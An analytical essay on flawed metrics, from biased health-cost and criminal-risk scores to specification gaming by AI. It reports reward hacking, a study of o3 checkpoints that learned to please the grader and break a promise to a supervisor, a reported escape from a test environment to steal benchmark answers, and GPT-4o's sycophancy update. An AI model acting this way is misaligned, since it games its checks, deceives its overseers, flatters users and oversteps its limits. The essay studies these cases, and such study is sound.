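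Validity tests can mislead if the measure used for comparison is also flawed. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, treats a new arrest as a new offense. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that count arrests, but that agreement would be weak evidence that any of them predicts crime.

Researchers disagree about whether such tests would have caught the health-cost problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a measure. Jacobs and Wallach think cost fails on discriminant validity, because so few of the selected patients were Black, and on predictive validity, because patients with the same predicted cost were not equally healthy. The answer depends on how someone runs the check, because cost and illness are highly correlated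 across all patients and the problem appears only when the comparison is made separately by race. Jacobs and Wallach also already had Obermeyer and colleagues' results, so they don't show that a developer would have thought to make that comparison.

Researchers now apply the same ideas to tests of AI models. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's framework to examine language models that grade other models' answers. The reward model that gave higher scores to confident specifics, even about things that don't exist, clearly lacks content validity. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) examines automated tests of AI agents, where errors can compound over several stages. For example, if each of three stages correlates at 0.9 with the one before and their errors are independent, the final score correlates with the original construct at only 0.73.

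### Social context and conflicting values

A measure that passes validity tests can still do harm in the wrong setting. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that computer scientists too often treat a model as a box with inputs and outputs and leave out the people and institutions around it. They describe five resulting "traps". The framing trap is leaving out part of a system that has to be fair as a whole. The portability trap is moving a tool into a setting it doesn't suit, and the formalism trap is assuming that a formula can express everything fairness means. The ripple effect trap is ignoring how people will change their behavior in response to the tool, including by gaming it. The solutionism trap is overlooking that the best answer may involve no technology.

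An audit of the health-cost algorithm alone would have left out the doctors, who made many of the final decisions about who joined the program and could in principle have corrected the scores. In practice, they corrected little of the bias, if any. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if patients had been picked at random within each band of scores, a difference that was not statistically significant. Picking those with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised it to 26.9%.

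Selbst and colleagues recommend that designers focus on process rather than solutions and include people in their model of the system. This is sensible, but every model leaves something out, and a designer can't tell from the list of traps which omissions will matter. For the health-cost algorithm, a narrow technical change removed most of the measured bias, although choosing the new target required knowledge of how health care works.

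People may also disagree about what a good result is. Diaz and Madaio (2024), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, distinguish this disagreement from the usual finding that a model performs worse for some groups on a fixed metric. Different communities may need different metrics. Research in India has found that fairness there involves caste and religion, which methods designed around American discrimination law don't address. Annotators from different demographic groups disagree about which posts count as hate speech, so a single "toxicity" score has to reflect some annotators' judgments over others'.

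Even when people agree on the goal, the same number can mean different things. Diaz and Madaio note that faster connections change how the time people spend on an item relates to its relevance to them. By the same logic, a user with a slow phone could seem more interested than one with a fast phone. They also argue that larger datasets include more communities and so make conflicts between metrics more likely. That seems right, but they argue from earlier research and don't measure how often an overall gain hides a loss for a particular community.

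### Who should choose the metric?

Thomas and Uminsky take one of their reasons for involving the people a system affects from Tom Slee's 2019 chapter *The Incompatible Incentives of Private Sector AI*. In their summary, people respond to an algorithm in ways that stop it from working as designed, so it needs outside rules about what people may do. Those rules involve value judgments, and the algorithm's owner has incentives to set the wrong rules. A platform might ban fake clicks, which cheat its advertisers, but tolerate clickbait that keeps people on the site. Slee suggests that journalists would be better placed than Facebook to deal with the ethical problems of its News Feed, because they don't share its financial incentives. But news organizations also compete for clicks, so journalists may have a conflict of interest too.

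The health-cost case partly supports Slee. The manufacturer began to change the target only after outsiders had found the problem. But it cooperated once it saw the results, so an owner's incentives don't always prevent a correction.

It is less clear that participation would have found the bias. Patients could have told the designers why they skip appointments, which might have cast doubt on cost as a measure, but they could not have known how much this changed the scores. *AI Can Be a Powerful Social Innovation for Public Health* (2025) uses this case to argue for community engagement, but researchers exposed the bias because they had access to data. Diaz and Madaio also favor participation, but point out that its methods come from town halls, focus groups and workshops, and may not work for systems with users worldwide. A group can also hold values that harm others, so designers can't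 simply adopt whatever each community prefers.

Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, adds that a committee with conflicting goals may settle on a metric that serves none of them. He recommends structured discussion to reach a compromise, but says it isn't worthwhile for many small problems. He also suggests anticipating how people could game a metric, keeping it secret, randomizing its weights, adding human judgment, and setting a standard to meet instead of a score to maximize. He warns that limits can become targets, as when airlines schedule crews right up to the maximum legal hours.

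Most of this advice is meant to prevent gaming and would not have helped with the health-cost algorithm. Secrecy could have kept the algorithm's bias hidden, because Obermeyer and colleagues needed its predictions to find the bias. Manheim accepts that secrecy reduces transparency and trust.

His advice to compare subgroups is more useful here. Suppose 80% of the pupils in one district are poor and average 60 on a test, while the rest average 90. In another district, 20% are poor and average 55, while the rest average 85. Both groups score higher in the first district, but its overall average is 66 and the second district's is 79, so a ranking by average would wrongly reward the second district even if nobody cheated.

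### Human judgment is biased too

Replacing a metric with human judgment can also do harm. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) used an algorithm to predict patients' risk of a heart attack and compared the predictions with doctors' decisions about whom to test. Doctors tested many low-risk patients who did not benefit and failed to test some high-risk ones. Differences in testing between shifts confirmed the pattern. Financial incentives can't easily explain errors in both directions. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain.

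Both men also worked on the health-cost study, and they and their colleagues conclude that biases of this kind "are fixable". An algorithm applies the same rule to every patient, so researchers can run it on thousands of records, measure a disparity and test a different target. Doing that with the habits of thousands of doctors is much harder. This is a good reason to try to repair a biased metric before abandoning it.

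But the repair depended on access that owners of commercial algorithms rarely give, and on a second measure, illness, to compare with cost. A trustworthy second measure is much harder to find for something like teaching quality.

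## How does this differ from specification gaming?

Hospital managers and bank employees gamed their metrics on purpose, whereas in specification gaming, also called reward hacking, the AI system itself exploits a badly chosen objective. Thomas and Uminsky mention this briefly, citing a reimplementation of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that learned to pass forever when passing was allowed. They treat such cases as a subset of the problem they study. They write that reward hacking usually refers to the algorithm's internal behavior, while they are mainly interested in systems that mix human and algorithmic behavior.

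### Gaming by the algorithm

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes several cases and their possible causes. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, had collected about 60 examples by then. Many come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

In one example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They rewarded the arm for the height of the red brick's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the brick. That face is one brick's height above the table when the red brick is stacked, but also when it is lying upside down on the table. Flipping the brick was much easier than lifting and placing it, so the arm learned to flip it. A fuller specification would also have required the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom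 face to line up with the top of the blue brick. Designers can easily forget such conditions because a person asked to stack two bricks would not turn one over.

The best-known case of specification gaming is a boat-racing game described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The game gave points for hitting targets along the course but none for making progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

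These examples show that specification gaming happens, but not how often, because Krakovna collected only failures. In *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced the list, she limited it to clear hacks and left out merely poor solutions. Whether a surprising solution counts as a hack depends on what the designer wanted. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the same inventiveness produced Move 37, which astonished Go experts and helped AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

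| | Thomas and Uminsky | Krakovna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the gaming? | Mostly people, such as managers, teachers and sellers of fake reviews | The AI system |
| Whose goal is missed? | That of users, patients, pupils or the public, and sometimes the organization's own | The designer's |
| What is the evidence? | Case studies of organizations and deployed systems | Mostly games, simulations and robot tasks |
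| Does greater capability make it worse? | Yes, because AI optimizes a metric more efficiently than people do | Probably, because a better algorithm finds loopholes that a weaker one misses |
| Who should fix it? | Organizations, together with the people affected | Researchers who design rewards and agents |

Some cases involve both kinds of gaming. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a system that recommends routes to drivers and earns reward when they are satisfied. It could satisfy them by giving better directions or by nudging them toward destinations that are easier to reach. The second strategy is similar to a video site changing its viewers' tastes to suit the videos it offers.

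### Whose goal is missed?

Specification gaming is defined by what the designer intended, so a system that does exactly what a selfish designer wants is not an example of it. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call a system directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, and socially aligned if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account everyone it affects.

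They illustrate the difference with the example of Mark, who builds a recommender to maximize engagement on a social network. The recommender increases political polarization. If Mark did not want this side effect, direct alignment has failed because the goal he specified was too narrow. If he learns of the polarization and carries on, social alignment has failed because the system is doing what he wants at other people's expense. The software and the harm can be the same in both cases.

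So to tell which kind of failure they have, engineers need to know what the operator does on learning of the harm, and examining the model won't show them that. The manufacturer of the health-cost algorithm worked with the researchers once it saw their results, which suggests a direct failure. If it had refused, the same algorithm would have become a social failure. The test is harder to apply to a company that avoids learning of the harm, and a platform that measures only engagement may never have to choose whether to fix it.

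The remedies differ too. A better reward can help the dismayed Mark, but the other Mark has no reason to use it, so Korinek and Balwit look to social norms, laws and regulation instead. They accept that society often disagrees about what it wants, so they call a system socially misaligned only if it goes against generally agreed choices. By that standard, a feed that makes people's views more conservative, as X's apparently did, is not clearly misaligned, since people disagree about whether that is bad.

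### Models that aim at the grader

Unlike the Lego arm, language models can often infer what their designers want, which makes a different kind of gaming possible. During training, a model might learn to predict what its grader (the process that scores its answers) will reward, and to do that instead of what its users or developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model acts the same as a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards the right behavior.

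Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy read that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. The other read the reverse. The documents described only what the grader and the leadership liked, never how AI models behave, so there was no behavior to imitate. If R is how often a copy uses single quotation marks, the measure is

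gap = R(grader wants single, leadership wants double) − R(grader wants double, leadership wants single).

A positive gap means the model favors the grader. For the main coding results, the researchers convert the rates to log-odds so that changes still show up when rates are already close to 0% or 100%. They first tried the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the leadership or users. The method mostly identified the right target, but on three of four tests the user-pleasing model slightly favored the grader.

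They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its training, none of which had received safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor grew as training went on, whether the grader was compared with the leadership, users or European law. The gaps between those three changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

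Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing its task. One copy of the model read documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy read the reverse. An early version of o3 broke the promise 40% of the time in the first case and 24% in the second. A late version broke it 87% and 9% of the time, so the difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so it was the belief that the grader rewarded honesty that changed its behavior.

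These results come from one training run and from unfinished versions of a model, so they can't show how released models behave. But they weaken the earlier contrast between staff who knowingly fake results and algorithms that follow instructions without intending to cheat. In one transcript, which the researchers chose for its clarity, the late version of the model noted that the leadership treats broken promises as failures, worked out that the grader would fail it for keeping its promise, and broke the promise. An English hospital manager facing a waiting-time target might have reasoned similarly.

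Training a model to cheat seems to strengthen the tendency. On short programming tasks, the average gap in the grader's favor was 33 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version that other researchers had trained to reward hack. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

Telling a model what its designers intended doesn't reliably prevent reward hacking either. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces a 2025 test by METR in which the rate of reward hacking on a task was 80%. When the prompt asked for only the methods the task's designer likely intended, the rate was 95%. The differences between prompts may be noise, but no prompt METR tried brought the rate below 70%.

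### Does the problem grow with capability?

Krakovna and colleagues expect the problem to become harder as AI improves. If a specification is slightly wrong, a weak algorithm may never find the flaw and will end up near the intended solution, but a strong one may find the flaw. Better algorithms therefore make precise specification more important, but they don't improve the specification.

The evidence since then supports part of this. Rogero, who writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but he reports mixed results on whether they cheat more often. In one comparison they did, except for OpenAI's GPT models, and in another they did, except for Anthropic's Claude models. In a third, more capable models cheated less. The institute has long warned of catastrophe from AI and would have reason to emphasize an upward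 trend, so Rogero's admission that the results conflict is fairly credible.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* concedes that most known examples of specification gaming are harmless and that designers can usually fix them by changing the objective. But it argues that more competent systems could be dangerous. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network will fall over and lie there whatever its goal, while a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal could rearrange the world to satisfy it. On this view, the harmless outcome of the boat race isn't reassuring, because the boat was too limited to do harm.

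Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw the opposite lesson from the same boat example in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They grant that training an agent to maximize a single objective over a long period invites this kind of failure, but predict that such agents will be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended real-world settings. They argue that an organization will not trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in lesser ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so society has many chances to intervene.

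This reply is strong when failures are easy to see, as with a thieving robot. It is weaker against a model that behaves well because it believes the grader rewards good behavior. Such a model could pass the early tests and act differently where no one is grading it. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem" and point out that AI also helps to detect it. But danger can arise before deployment. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company to steal a benchmark's answers.

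Narayanan and Kapoor also treat social media as an exception to their optimism. When a self-driving car crashes, everyone can see which product failed, but harm from a feed is hard to trace to the algorithm. They argue that market forces were not enough to align companies' revenue with the public's interest. They therefore agree with Thomas and Uminsky that recommenders can do harm for years without failing any test their owners care about, and neither pair needs a prediction about superintelligence to make this point.

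### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes had each looked useful alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Before the launch, automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in A/B tests, which compare versions on small groups of users, seemed to like the new model. Some expert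 testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

Both framings explain this case. In Thomas and Uminsky's terms, OpenAI treated clicks on a button as a measure of what was good for people, the mistake Thomas describes in her 2026 post on AI coding. In Krakovna's terms, training raised the reward without producing the helpful answers the designers wanted. Since OpenAI was unhappy with the result and reversed it, this was a failure of direct alignment, even though the people at risk were users.

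The case is a warning about using several metrics. OpenAI had several, and adding one made things worse. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are

candid = 0.8 − 0.3w  
flattering = 0.6 + 0.3w.

Training favors the candid answer as long as w is below one third. Above that, it favors flattery, even though the main signal is still present and correct. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a new signal can do harm even if it has some use.

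A weighted sum is the kind of single score that Thomas and Uminsky warn against. Training has to rank answers, but it can do so without adding the signals together. If designers first rejected any answer scoring below 0.7 on the main signal, and only then ranked the rest by thumbs ratings, the candid answer would win regardless of the weights. OpenAI made a similar change to its launch process when it promised to treat behavior problems as reasons to block a release. But Manheim warns that such limits can become targets too.

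Theory also suggests when combining reward models should help. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* measures a proxy by how much information it contains about what the designer really wants. For a goal G and two signals A and B, that information is

I(G; A, B) = I(G; A) + I(G; B | A),

where the last term is what B reveals about the goal that A doesn't. A second reward model that repeats the first one's judgments adds almost nothing. Merging the two into one score can never add information and may lose some, so a badly weighted mixture can be worse than A alone. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* applies its result to combined rewards as well, including mixtures of test results, human feedback and written principles. Combining them may improve a proxy without making it safe for a highly capable agent.

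The A/B tests failed as a check for the same reason. Like the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, they measured whether people liked the answers, so they had the same flaw and couldn't reveal it. OpenAI had no launch evaluation that tracked sycophancy.

Qualitative accounts did better, because the testers were the only people in the process who noticed anything wrong. But their warning was vague. They worried more about tone and style than about flattery, and a company that delayed every release that someone found slightly odd might release very little. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out fine, so we can't tell from this case how accurate those doubts are. The case does suggest that listening to testers achieves little if the company can always overrule them when the numbers are good.

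The OpenAI case also complicates the advice to involve the people affected. OpenAI did ask users, in the sense that it counted their approval, and they approved. Longer conversations with users, particularly those who relied on ChatGPT for personal advice, might have revealed more. OpenAI says it had not made that use a priority.

### Two research communities

Thomas and Uminsky come from AI ethics, which concentrates on fairness, accountability and present harms, but they also cite Krakovna's list and other alignment research, which is fairly unusual. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 papers on AI safety and ethics from twelve conferences. They found that 83.1% of co-author links join people in the same field. For links between papers that share authors, the figure was 71.2%. 5% of papers account for more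 than 85% of the connections between the fields.

The two fields are less divided than these figures suggest. The author network includes only people with at least two papers, and by Roytburg and Miller's keyword count, 51% of them had done work that touched on both fields.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, classed 95.4% of 3,555 AI ethics and AI safety papers as disengaged from the other field, leaving out 19 whose full text they could not get. A language model assigned the scores, and the researchers checked a sample. The "disengaged" category includes any paper that keeps to its own subject, as most papers in most fields do, so the label does not imply a refusal to talk. A better sign of distance is that 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field.

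Both fields nevertheless study unsuitable metrics, misleading benchmarks and the question of what to reward. Of the 59 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh consider real attempts to bridge the two fields, about a quarter deal with reward models, compared with a tenth of the disengaged papers.
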